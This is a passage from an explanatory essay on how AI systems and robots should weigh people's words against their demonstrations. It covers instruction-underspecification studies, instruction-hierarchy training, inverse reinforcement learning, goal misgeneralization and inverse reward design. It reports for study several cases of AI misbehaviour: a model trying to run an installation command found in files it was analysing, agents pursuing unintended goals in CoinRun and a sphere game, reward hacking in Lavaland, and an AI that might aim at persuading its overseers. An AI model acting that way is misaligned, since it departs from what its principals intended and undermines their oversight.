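Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured what people leave out of instructions. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.) They showed 50 college students videos of a simulated robot doing 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or sorting food by colour. The students, who had no experience with robots, wrote 750 instructions in total, each saying what they would naturally say to get another person to do the task. Xu and Wu specified a person because people may speak more literally to a robot, so the results may overstate what someone would leave out when writing for a machine.

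Xu and Wu divided each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination. A task with K events thus has 3K items to convey. They calculated three ratios for each instruction:

- coverage = items the instruction conveys in any way ÷ 3K
- groundedness = items it specifies directly, so that nobody has to work them out from the scene ÷ 3K
- decomposition = events it states separately ÷ K

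If there are three black objects, "Put all the black objects in the bin" conveys all nine items, so its coverage is 1. But it states one event instead of three, so its decomposition is 1/3.

| Average for each instruction | Tasks with one event | Tasks with three or more events |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 9.1 words | 15.8 words |
| Coverage | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Groundedness | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Decomposition | 1.00 | 0.21 |

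The students wrote less than twice as many words for the longer tasks and left out about a quarter of the items altogether. They tended to list the steps when the objects had nothing in common, but often gave a rule or a purpose instead when one could cover everything. This is sensible with a human helper, who can work out the steps from "Clear the table."

Robots are worse at it. Xu and Wu used a language model to write different versions of the instructions for 120 simulated tasks, and tried them on three robot policies. The most successful policy, π0.5, completed 38.0% of the tasks when the instruction named every action, object and destination and listed every step. Changing one aspect of the instruction at a time lowered its success rate, in comparisons on the same tasks:

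| Change to the instruction | Example | Drop in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| It describes things instead of naming them | "the yellow fruit" | 2.8 |
| It gives the result instead of the action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 4.5 |
| It groups several objects under one verb | "Put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin" | 7.6 |
| It covers several objects with one description | "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" | 10.4 |
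| It omits the object and the destination | "Put it away" | 11.1 |
| It gives only the purpose | "I want to clear the table" | 15.2 |

The policy could usually find the yellow fruit by looking, but it was much worse at working out a goal from a purpose or steps from a summary. The other two policies showed the same pattern. The missing steps also mattered more on longer tasks, where people are most likely to leave them out.

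The most explicit instructions worked best, which is some support for relying on words. But even with those instructions, π0.5 failed on 62% of the tasks, so much of the difficulty lay in carrying out the instruction. Another policy, π0-FAST, rose from 8.2% to 19.5% on tasks with several steps when Xu and Wu gave it the same steps one at a time. None of the robots received a demonstration along with the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show which they would have followed if the two had conflicted.

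Written reward functions also omit things, and a robot may drive through lava because its designer never thought to mention it. The study suggests that ordinary instructions leave large gaps, and that these grow with the task. A robot told to clear the table has to infer what the person wants before it can obey. People could write fuller instructions, or the robot could ask about what's missing, but both lose some of the speed that made words attractive.

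### What developers tell their models

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to respect both the explicit wording of an instruction and the intent behind it. One of its examples of a misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop". OpenAI also tells models not to apply an instruction they suspect is mistaken, which conflicts with a strict version of the view. In March 2026, OpenAI added that a model should fill in the details of an underspecified instruction while carefully limiting side effects. It revised the Spec again on 18 August, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a clarification of how to handle "false or unsupported premises" among the changes.

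Anthropic also has reservations about literal reading, though more about its own rules than about users' instructions. It warns that a model can apply a rule badly by following it too rigidly or by using it in a situation nobody anticipated. It prefers to explain its reasons so that Claude can apply broad principles, and *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is its main attempt to do so. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Since training involves many examples, Anthropic is in effect ranking a written description above examples, at least as a standard for its own work. How Claude should treat a user whose example contradicts their instruction is a separate question.

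OpenAI's ranking in the October 2025 Spec doesn't settle that matter either. It puts OpenAI's own fixed rules at the top, followed by its other rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally defaults that context can override. A demonstration might count as context, but then it could override only a default, not the user's words. Images and quoted text have no authority unless someone with authority grants it. That rule covers only which material the model should take instructions from, so a user can still supply an example as a photograph. A photograph of an orange crate on a shelf contains no instruction, but the model could use it to work out what the user wants.

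### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can train a model to follow such a ranking by giving it simulated conflicts. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) built 9,544 of them. Each pairs a system message, which normally comes from the developer and ranks higher, with a user message. In one example, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, markers that label a piece of text. The user's message asks the model to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. The right response is to put tags around the user's request without carrying it out.

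A short program works out the right and wrong responses, and the training makes the model more likely to prefer the right one. Chen and colleagues then tested two models on conflicts unlike those in the training, and compared each model's performance on a task with and without a conflicting instruction. After training, Qwen3.5-9B kept 34.3 percentage points more of its normal performance during a conflict, and Gemma4-12B-it kept 19.4 points more. In one test, the original Qwen model was supposed to analyse some software but tried to run an installation command it found in the files. After training, it summarised the software and asked before installing anything. The researchers did not test the models against attackers who adapt to the training.

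The training data also include pairs in which the two instructions are swapped, which changes the correct response. The model therefore has to learn which message an instruction is in, because the wording alone doesn't determine which one to follow. This helps when a web page contradicts the user, but it doesn't resolve the storeroom case, where the lifts and the sentence both come from the worker and so have the same rank.

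OpenAI has its models follow the later of two instructions with the same rank. If a robot did this and counted demonstrations as instructions, it would follow the worker's sentence and the nurse's note, because each came after the demonstration. But if the nurse had written the same note before carrying the same vials to the fridge, the robot would chill the saline.

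## The view that the demonstrated target decides

If the robot obeys the latest instruction, whether it chills the insulin or the saline depends on when the nurse wrote the note. A robot that always pursued the demonstrated target would make the same choice regardless of when the note was written, but in this case it would always chill the wrong vials.

### The case for following what people show

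People can often do things they can't describe. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of driving. A driver balances many aims at once. It is hard to write a reward function that trades them off exactly as the driver does, but the driver can demonstrate the trade-off by driving.

A wrong name also doesn't change what the person was handling. The worker chose and lifted the orange crate before picking the wrong colour word, so the mistake didn't affect the lifts. The nurse's mistake came earlier, in misidentifying the vials, so it spoiled the demonstration but not the note, which only describes what should be cold. Demonstrations are therefore a better guide than descriptions when people misname things, and a worse one when they misidentify them.

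An AI can follow a demonstration by copying the movements or by pursuing their goal. If somebody moves the crate half a metre, a robot that copies the worker's movements will close its gripper on air, while one that has inferred the goal can reach for the crate in its new place. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences, quotes the field's founding paper on another advantage of inferring the goal, that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour.

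### From actions to a reward function

That founding paper is Ng and Russell (2000), *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their learner is given the possible states of the world, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It is also given the demonstrator's policy, or at least some observations of it, but not the reward function.

The method assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. A candidate reward function therefore passes only if no other action would have done better by its standard. In every state, and for every alternative action *a*, this has to hold:

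average V(s′) after the demonstrated action ≥ average V(s′) after action *a*

Here s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from there by carrying on as before. Each possible next state counts toward the average in proportion to its probability. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from the definition of an optimal policy.

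A reward function that gives every state 0 passes the test, because no action then earns more reward than any other. Many other reward functions also pass. Ng and Russell suggested picking the one under which the demonstrated policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

Inferring a reward function from a demonstration works less well when people make mistakes, since there may be no useful reward function that makes a flawed demonstration optimal. Abbeel and Ng found a way to learn from demonstrations without knowing the true reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a learner that matches the demonstrator's average total of every feature earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. For example, a robot taxi that matches a human driver on motorway miles, left turns and everything else the driver cares about does as well as the driver by the driver's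 own standard.

Many different mixtures of routes have the same averages, however. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them by matching the averages and otherwise favouring no route over another. This gives a formula for the probability of a trajectory:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) ÷ Z(θ)

- ζ (zeta) is a trajectory, one whole sequence of states and actions, such as a taxi's route.
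- f_ζ is the list of the trajectory's feature totals, such as its miles of motorway and its number of left turns.
- θ (theta) is the list of weights, one for each feature.
- θ · f_ζ is the trajectory's total reward, which is each feature total times its weight, all added up.
- exp means raising *e*, about 2.718, to that power.
- Z(θ) is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

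Routes with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. The formula allows for a driver who usually takes a good route but occasionally takes a poor one. Some earlier models applied the exponential to each turn instead of to the whole route. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first street. Those models give the third route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, although the driver has no reason to prefer any of them.

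The learner adjusts only the weights, θ. It starts with a guess, works out the average feature totals that the guess predicts, and compares them with the demonstrations:

change in each weight ∝ demonstrated average − predicted average

If the model predicts three left turns per trip and the drivers average two, the learner lowers the weight on left turns. It repeats this until the averages match, and the resulting weights make the demonstrations most probable.

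Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They described the roads with 22 features, such as the number of lanes and the kind of turn. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and had it predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations. On average, the predictions matched 78.8% of the distance the drivers travelled, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

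The drivers' behaviour therefore contained information that "take the fastest route" leaves out, which supports learning from demonstrations. But that short description already accounts for most of the distance they drove. People also chose the 22 features, so the learner could discover only preferences that those features could express.

### Seven rules that fit the same lifts

Return to the storeroom with two crates, and suppose that in all three lifts the orange crate is also the nearest and the heaviest. The worker might be following any of seven rules:

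- shelve the crate that is orange, the one that is nearest, or the one that is heaviest
- shelve the crate that is orange and nearest, orange and heaviest, or nearest and heaviest
- shelve the crate that is all three

All the rules predict each lift equally well, so the Bayes factor between any two rules is 1 for each lift. These factors multiply, so the total is still 1 after 300 lifts. This is the formal version of the problem of what "dax" names when the worker points at a crate.

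The maximum-entropy formula doesn't avoid the problem. Let each feature count 1 if a crate has it and 0 if it doesn't. The orange crate's reward is the sum of the three weights, and the red crate's is 0. The worker never lifts the red crate, so the learner would keep raising the weights forever. Suppose it stops when they add up to 3. The table gives the model's probability that the worker lifts the orange crate, first in the original layout and then after someone makes the red crate the nearest and heaviest.

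| Weights on orange, nearest and heaviest | Original layout | Red crate nearest and heaviest |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0, 3, 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 95% | 27% |

A learner that starts with all the weights at 0 will raise them together and end up with those in the bottom row. In the new layout, it will predict that the worker chooses the red crate. Engineers often penalise large weights, but a penalty on their total size doesn't favour any of these rows, because the weights in each row add up to 3.

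*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) gives a counting rule for cases like this, in a setting where one player responds to another's fixed strategy. If the number of available actions minus one is smaller than the number of features, the learner can't recover the weights. With two crates, the learner has only one comparison from which to find three weights.

A different demonstration helps much more than a repeated one. If the worker lifts the orange crate while the red one is nearest and heaviest, that single lift rules out every rule except "orange". But to choose such a demonstration, the worker has to know which coincidences might mislead the robot. Even the worker's false description would help, since someone who writes "red crate" is probably choosing by colour.

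An ambiguous demonstration can lead a learner to get someone's preferences backwards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also describes a hypothetical assistant that books flights for Alice. She strongly prefers non-stop flights (a weight of −5 for each stop), dislikes flying at night (−3) and likes to save money (−1 for each unit of price). The assistant learns −5 for each stop, but +2 for a night flight and +1 for each unit of price, so it favours night flights and higher prices.

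| Flight | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| **First trip: price 7, non-stop, night (chosen)** | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| **Second trip: price 8, non-stop, night (chosen)** | −11 | 10 |
| Price 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Price 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights predict both of Alice's choices. But if the next trip offers a non-stop day flight for 3 and a non-stop night flight for 9, the assistant will book the night flight, even though Alice would much prefer the day flight. The learned reward is 11 for the night flight and 3 for the day flight.

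Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, point out that people can also describe the same actions in different ways. Someone washing dishes in the kitchen could have been told to go there and do the dishes, or to clean whatever was left on the dining table. They trained a model to write extra instructions for recorded routes and treated each new pairing as another expert demonstration. This assumes that the route is right and that any instruction that fits it is acceptable. Yet the two dishwashing instructions would lead to different actions if there were also dirty dishes by the sink.

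### What behaviour can identify

Not all ambiguity does harm. Doubling every reward, or adding ten points to each, leaves the order of preference unchanged. Another harmless change gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and alters the rewards like this:

new reward(s, a) = old reward(s, a) + γ × average Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count slightly less. If γ is 1, the doorway has a potential of 5, and every other state has a potential of 0, the robot gains five points when it steps into the doorway and loses them when it steps out, so it has no reason to change its route.

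*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that behaviour alone identifies a reward function only up to changes of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for more general states and actions, in which the rewards can also differ in any way in situations that never arise. Both results assume that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model and that the learner knows how actions change the world.

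Situations that never arise matter more for conflicts between words and examples. If the nearest crate is orange every time someone lifts one, the behaviour doesn't determine what should happen in a room where it isn't. Even the doorway bonus can cause trouble if the builders move the door, because a learner that recorded it as a reward for walking in a certain direction will keep collecting it. Varied surroundings help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that learned rewards will transfer to new environments if the training environments differ enough in what actions lead to, even when the learner can't fully identify the reward function.

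Researchers have also narrowed the set of possible rewards with extra assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out all the reward functions that fit a given policy and then favours simple ones. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* requires only a reward function that produces approximately the same behaviour as the true one. Such a reward function is enough to predict or imitate someone, but a robot choosing between "red" and the orange crate needs to know what the worker wanted.

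Every one of these methods also needs an observation model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no such model will ever be completely accurate, however much psychology it incorporates, so it matters how much a small error distorts the result. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model almost always produces a wrong reward function. The same paper describes a 2023 result that when actions can vary continuously, as a robot arm's do, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

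The vial case shows how this can happen. The earlier calculation gave the demonstration a factor of 90 and counted the nurse's three vials as one piece of evidence. A learner that wrongly assumes the slips are independent would multiply 90 × 90 × 90 and get 729,000. With the same factor of 1/18 for the words and the same prior of 100 to 1 in favour of insulin, the odds change from 20 to 1 for chilling the insulin to 405 to 1 for chilling the saline.

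### Separating goals from mistakes

The obvious remedy, learning what a person wants and what mistakes they make at the same time, is impossible from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy: p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and errors. To make the learner's task as easy as they can, they give it a full description of the environment and of what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. The learner has to split π into a planner and a reward function, with no starting assumptions about either.

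It can't find a unique answer because, whatever the reward function is, some planner would still produce π, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. The nurse might want the saline cold and be competent, or want the insulin cold and have mixed up the vials. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make the AI's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

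Scientists often face many explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy:

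- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person's only wish is to do exactly what they do. Each action that π selects earns 1 and every other action 0, and the planner takes whichever earns most at that moment.
- The person hates everything they do. Each action that π selects earns −1 and every other action 0, and the planner takes whichever earns least.

These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. Sensible explanations also have opposites that fit equally well. Reversing the sign of any reward function, and having the planner reverse it back, leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program only slightly longer. A nurse who wanted the insulin to spoil, and who reliably acted against that wish, would carry the same vials and write the same note.

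Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Among their reasons are that a sensible explanation has to include exact facts about people's biases, such as how much a random number influences the price someone will pay for chocolate and why it has less influence for wine, and that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. The argument doesn't depend much on the conjecture, because a preference for simplicity already can't identify a person's goals if it can't distinguish them from their exact opposites.

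The result does depend on the programming language being reasonable. Somebody could make the correct explanation of human behaviour the simplest one by designing a language that expresses it as the single character "0", but they would need to know the explanation already.

One reply is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" they didn't get from observation, such as which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think a few simple ones might be enough for a machine. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the taxi study, but it does imply that the study's assumption that drivers mostly choose good routes came from the researchers and not from the GPS records.

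Others have suggested different measures of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the absurd explanations also run quickly. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the list, but they expect mixtures of those pairs to satisfy the requirement.

A more promising idea is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confident manner that he will. The two programs that would produce this same decision look quite different. But inferring Alice's goal from her program requires knowing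 that a variable called "cards" really represents the cards, and the variables in a human brain don't have names.

*Supervised Reward Inference* describes learning the connection between behaviour and rewards from data. This requires examples for which somebody already knows the rewards, so the assumptions about that connection come from the examples.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to the nurse's note, because a policy covers everything a person does, including what they write. The robot can treat the note as evidence that the nurse wants cold insulin only if it assumes that nurses usually write what they want. The theorem is therefore an objection to relying on demonstrations without assumptions, and gives no reason to trust descriptions more.

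### Goal misgeneralization

Trained agents can learn the wrong goal the same way the learner in the storeroom did. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. A model receives correct feedback throughout training, but in a new situation it skilfully pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs through a level from left to right, dodges enemies and collects a coin, normally at the far right. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the game and then moved the coin. The agent ran past it to the end of the level.

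Shah and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment with ten training runs, drawing on almost 100 million computer-generated levels, and averaged the scores over 1,000 games. The agent scored nearly as well when they made the coin invisible, which suggests it had been hitting coins by accident on its way to the end. As with the crates, the number of levels made no difference as long as the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers put the coin at random positions in the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was.

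The CoinRun agent learned from a reward rather than a demonstration, but the reward had the same gap. It was correct in every level the agent trained on, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so the reward could not show which of the two was the goal.

In another of their cases, a demonstration actually conflicts with a reward. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it often had an expert partner that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a partner that always went in the wrong order. The agent kept following and collecting penalties, although its observations included its past rewards, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random. The demonstrated target decided what this agent did, and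 nothing in its training had taught it to check whether the demonstrator was any good.

Language models can learn the wrong rule from a handful of examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each expression had two unknowns, and the computer always asked the user for their values before answering. The written instructions told the model to give the answer once it knew all the values. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher often replied, "What's 6?" It followed the examples instead of the instructions because every example had the computer ask a question first.

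Shah and colleagues discuss more varied training as one remedy. In one of their games, agents that trained for only 25 steps at a time kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, because there had nearly always been monsters during training. Agents that trained for 100 steps at a time learned to stop. The developers of the sphere-visiting agent also suggested training it with a wider range of partners. But designers have to guess before training which coincidences matter, and an ordinary training set contains many. Shah and colleagues also suggest inspecting a model's internal computation, or keeping every goal that fits the training and deferring to people when those goals conflict.

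Since they designed many of their cases to produce the problem, the cases show that it can happen but not how often it does.

### Examples as pointers to a concept

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, considers a more ambitious version of learning from examples. An AI would first build a detailed model of the world from unlabelled observations. People would then show it a few examples of what they want, and it would find the concept in its model that the examples have in common and try to bring about more of it. A few pictures of good bridges might be enough if the AI already had the concept of a good bridge. The examples would indicate which concept people meant, and most of the concept's content would come from the AI's own model.

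That would reduce the number of examples needed in the storeroom. A robot that already knew how people organise shelves might consider "orange crate" and "heaviest crate" but never "crate lifted on a Tuesday". Steiner still expects the design to fail, because many concepts besides the intended one fit the examples about as well. An image classifier may recognise dogs by the texture of their fur, or partly by the grass behind them. Learning about the world first helps in the same way as more data would, but Steiner sees no guarantee that the AI's model will contain the human concept at all, since the AI might divide up the world quite differently.

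His most interesting objection is that a cleverer AI could do worse. Those examples are in the training set because people put them there, and an AI that discovered this might aim for whatever people would select, including things designed to persuade them. It would be learning what people select instead of what the examples were meant to show. The same problem arises when labels reflect the habits of the labeller.

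Steiner found little help in the philosophy of reference, because much of it treats reference as a property of sentences, while a machine needs an account of how a listener interprets them. He concludes that the AI would have to reason about human intentions and categories. For example, an AI that looked for what the nurse's three vials have in common would find saline, and it could arrive at insulin only by considering what the nurse was trying to do.

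## The view that both are evidence of a hidden intention

On this view, the robot treats the three vials and the nurse's note as evidence of what the nurse wanted, rather than as instructions to obey. The robot can't observe the nurse's goal, but that goal makes some actions and sentences more likely than others. The robot therefore reasons backwards from what the nurse did and wrote to the goal that best explains both. Inverse reinforcement learning already treats demonstrations this way. Doing the same with descriptions requires a model of how people write descriptions, including bad ones.

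### A written reward as an observation

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed such a model for written reward functions. In its example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a function that rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Then the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered. Her function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that maximises the function may drive straight in. In the places where she tested the robot, a function that penalised lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour as hers.

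Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot should treat Alice's function as an observation about what she wants, and interpret it in the setting she wrote it for. They call the task of inferring the true reward from the written one inverse reward design (IRD). Their observation model assumes that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the training world:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w\* · φ̃)

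- w̃ is the list of weights the designer writes down, the proxy reward.
- w\* is the list of weights that would express what the designer really wants.
- M̃ is the training world, meaning its layout and what each action does there.
- φ̃ is the list of average feature totals that a robot following w̃ would collect in the training world.
- w\* · φ̃ is the value of that behaviour by the designer's true standard.
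- β is the robot's assumption about how good the designer is at writing reward functions.

Suppose one function would produce behaviour worth one point more to Alice than another would. If β is 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to write the better one; if β is 3, she is about 20 times as likely. If β is 0, she writes at random and the robot learns nothing from her.

Bayes' rule turns the model around:

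P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β × w\* · φ̃) ÷ Z̃(w\*)

P(w\*) is the prior, and Z̃(w\*) is the sum of the exponential term over every function the designer could have written. Without dividing by Z̃(w\*), the robot would favour any candidate that gives more points to everything.

The training world has no lava, so the total for lava in φ̃ is 0 and the weight on lava doesn't affect the result. The Bayes factor between "Alice hates lava" and "Alice loves lava" is therefore 1, as it was between the seven rules that fit the same lifts. Whatever number Alice's function assigns to lava, the robot's estimate of how she feels about lava doesn't change.

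Z̃ is hard to calculate because the robot would have to plan a route for every function Alice might have written. One shortcut Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried replaces it with the sum over possible routes from maximum-entropy IRL, raised to the power β. The robot then works out how it would behave in the training world under Alice's function, and infers her reward as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. This converts her description into demonstrations, so the robot can weigh it in the same way as actual demonstrations.

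The conversion also loses one advantage of words, which is that "every crate except the ones marked fragile" covers crates that haven't arrived yet. If no fragile crate was in the room when the worker wrote this, IRD gives the exception no weight, because the robot would have behaved the same without it. That is sensible for a number a designer typed in without much thought, but not for a clause somebody added on purpose.

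The setting also affects how much the robot can learn from the word "red". Suppose the worker writes a function that rewards shelving the reddest crate in the room. If the orange crate is the only one there, this function produces the right behaviour but provides no evidence about what the worker would want if a red crate arrived the next day. If a red crate is already on the floor, the function would make the robot shelve that crate instead, so a competent designer who wanted the orange one shelved probably wouldn't write it.

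### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a simulated grid they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, apart from the targets. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared robots that used IRD with a literal robot that simply maximised the written function, and counted how often each ran into lava. There were four versions of the test:

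- **Side effects:** The robot can recognise lava, but the designer wrote the function for maps without any.
- **Reward hacking:** Two sensors each report the type of terrain. They always agree in training, but in the test, lava looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- **Raw observations:** The robot receives 50 measurements of each square, none of which stands for lava. The designer fits a reward function to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, worth 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
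- **Classifier:** The designer trains a program to sort squares into targets, dirt and grass, and attaches the same three values to its answers. The program has no category for lava.

A robot whose reward estimates allow for lava being bad may still enter it if the robot maximises the average estimate, because it then ignores its uncertainty and acts as though the average weights were the true ones. The IRD robots therefore planned cautiously. They drew a sample of weights that fitted the written function, gave each square the lowest score it received from any weights in the sample, and took the best route by those scores. Lava scored badly because some of the weights strongly penalised it.

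The IRD robots ran into lava much less often than the literal robot. When the sensors disagreed, they headed for a target that both sensors recognised, since a reward function based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training. They also avoided lava when they had only raw measurements. Every robot did worse in the classifier version, the literal robot because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square on a map for a target. The IRD robots had to infer the reward from routes planned over terrain that the classifier had already sorted, which made it harder to work out both the weights and how uncertain to be about them.

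These results don't show how much of the improvement came from inferring the reward and how much from planning cautiously, because the literal robot did neither. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that avoids whatever it can't evaluate will also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers set the written functions themselves or drew them at random, so the experiment didn't include mistakes made by real designers. They also assumed that errors are independent and left systematic errors to future work.

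Even when IRD works as intended, it may learn little from one written function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight-booking assistant like the one in *Goal Misgeneralization*, except that Alice writes its reward function herself. She adjusts the weights on price and the number of stops until it picks the $7 non-stop flight she wants. It never wrongly picks a night flight while she does this, so she forgets to penalise them. IRD can conclude only that the $7 flight was the best one available. It can't tell whether Alice would accept a night flight to save money, and a person couldn't reasonably be expected to work that out from the same information.

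### Reading a description pragmatically

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD with how people interpret each other's sentences. If somebody says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. This interpretation is pragmatic, meaning that it takes into account what else the speaker could have said.

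Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation. Suppose a speaker can see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and refers to one of them with the single word "blue". A literal listener would think the blue square and the blue circle equally likely. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. In the model, speakers choose each word in proportion to the chance that a literal listener would pick the right object after hearing it. A speaker who means the circle says "blue" a third of the time, and one who means the blue square says it half the time. The Bayes factor is 1/2 ÷ 1/3 = 1.5 in favour of the blue square, which raises its probability from 50% to 60%. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, call this approach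 the rational speech act framework.

In the comparison with IRD, the reward designer is the speaker, and a robot that maximises the written function is the literal listener. The IRD robot is the pragmatic listener, who considers why the speaker chose those words.

But the two models treat false descriptions differently. The literal listener in Frank and Goodman's model rules out every object that the word is false of, so a speaker who wanted the orange crate would never call it red. A robot that used this model unchanged would be certain that the worker wanted the red crate, and no number of lifts could change that. IRD requires only that the written function produce good behaviour, not that it be true of anything.

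Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, applied the same idea to ordinary language. They imagine a guide teaching someone to pick mushrooms. The guide can give an instruction to pick a certain mushroom, or a description such as "spotted mushrooms are worth 2 points". A false description can still be useful if the only spotted mushroom in the patch is a good one. In simulations with nine kinds of mushroom, guides who cared only about the current patch often gave instructions or exaggerated descriptions. Guides who also cared about later patches increasingly gave true descriptions, because false ones would mislead the learner there. A learner who doesn't know how far ahead the guide is thinking can infer that along with the rewards.

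No people took part in these simulations, but the result suggests a reason to take the nurse's note more literally than the worker's. The worker's order, "Put the red crate on the top shelf," applies once, so a rough description is enough if it picks out the right crate. The nurse has more reason to get the name right, because "Keep the insulin in the fridge" is a standing order that will apply to vials neither the nurse nor the robot has seen yet.

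### The crates and the vials in odds form

To interpret a slip of the pen, both kinds of model need an estimate of how often people make one. The error rates below are illustrative, and those for the crates favour the demonstration less than those in the earlier storeroom calculation.

Take the storeroom with the red crate nearby and even prior odds. A worker who wants the orange crate on the shelf lifts it 95% of the time, and a worker who wants the red one lifts the orange one by mistake 5% of the time. One demonstration therefore favours orange by 19 to 1. The word "red" favours the red crate by 9 to 1. If the three lifts are independent, the odds for orange are:

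19 × 19 × 19 ÷ 9 ≈ 762 to 1

If a single confusion explains all three lifts (perhaps the worker misread a delivery sheet), they count as one piece of evidence, as in the earlier calculation, and the odds are 19 to 9, a probability of 68%.

A robot usually won't know which of these is right. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the lifts share one cause and a 90% chance that they are independent. The probability of three orange lifts is then:

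- if the worker wants the red crate: 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0051
- if the worker wants the orange crate: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.867

Dividing the second number by the first gives a factor of about 170, and allowing for the word "red" leaves odds of about 19 to 1. A one-in-ten chance of a shared mistake lowers the odds from 762 to 19.

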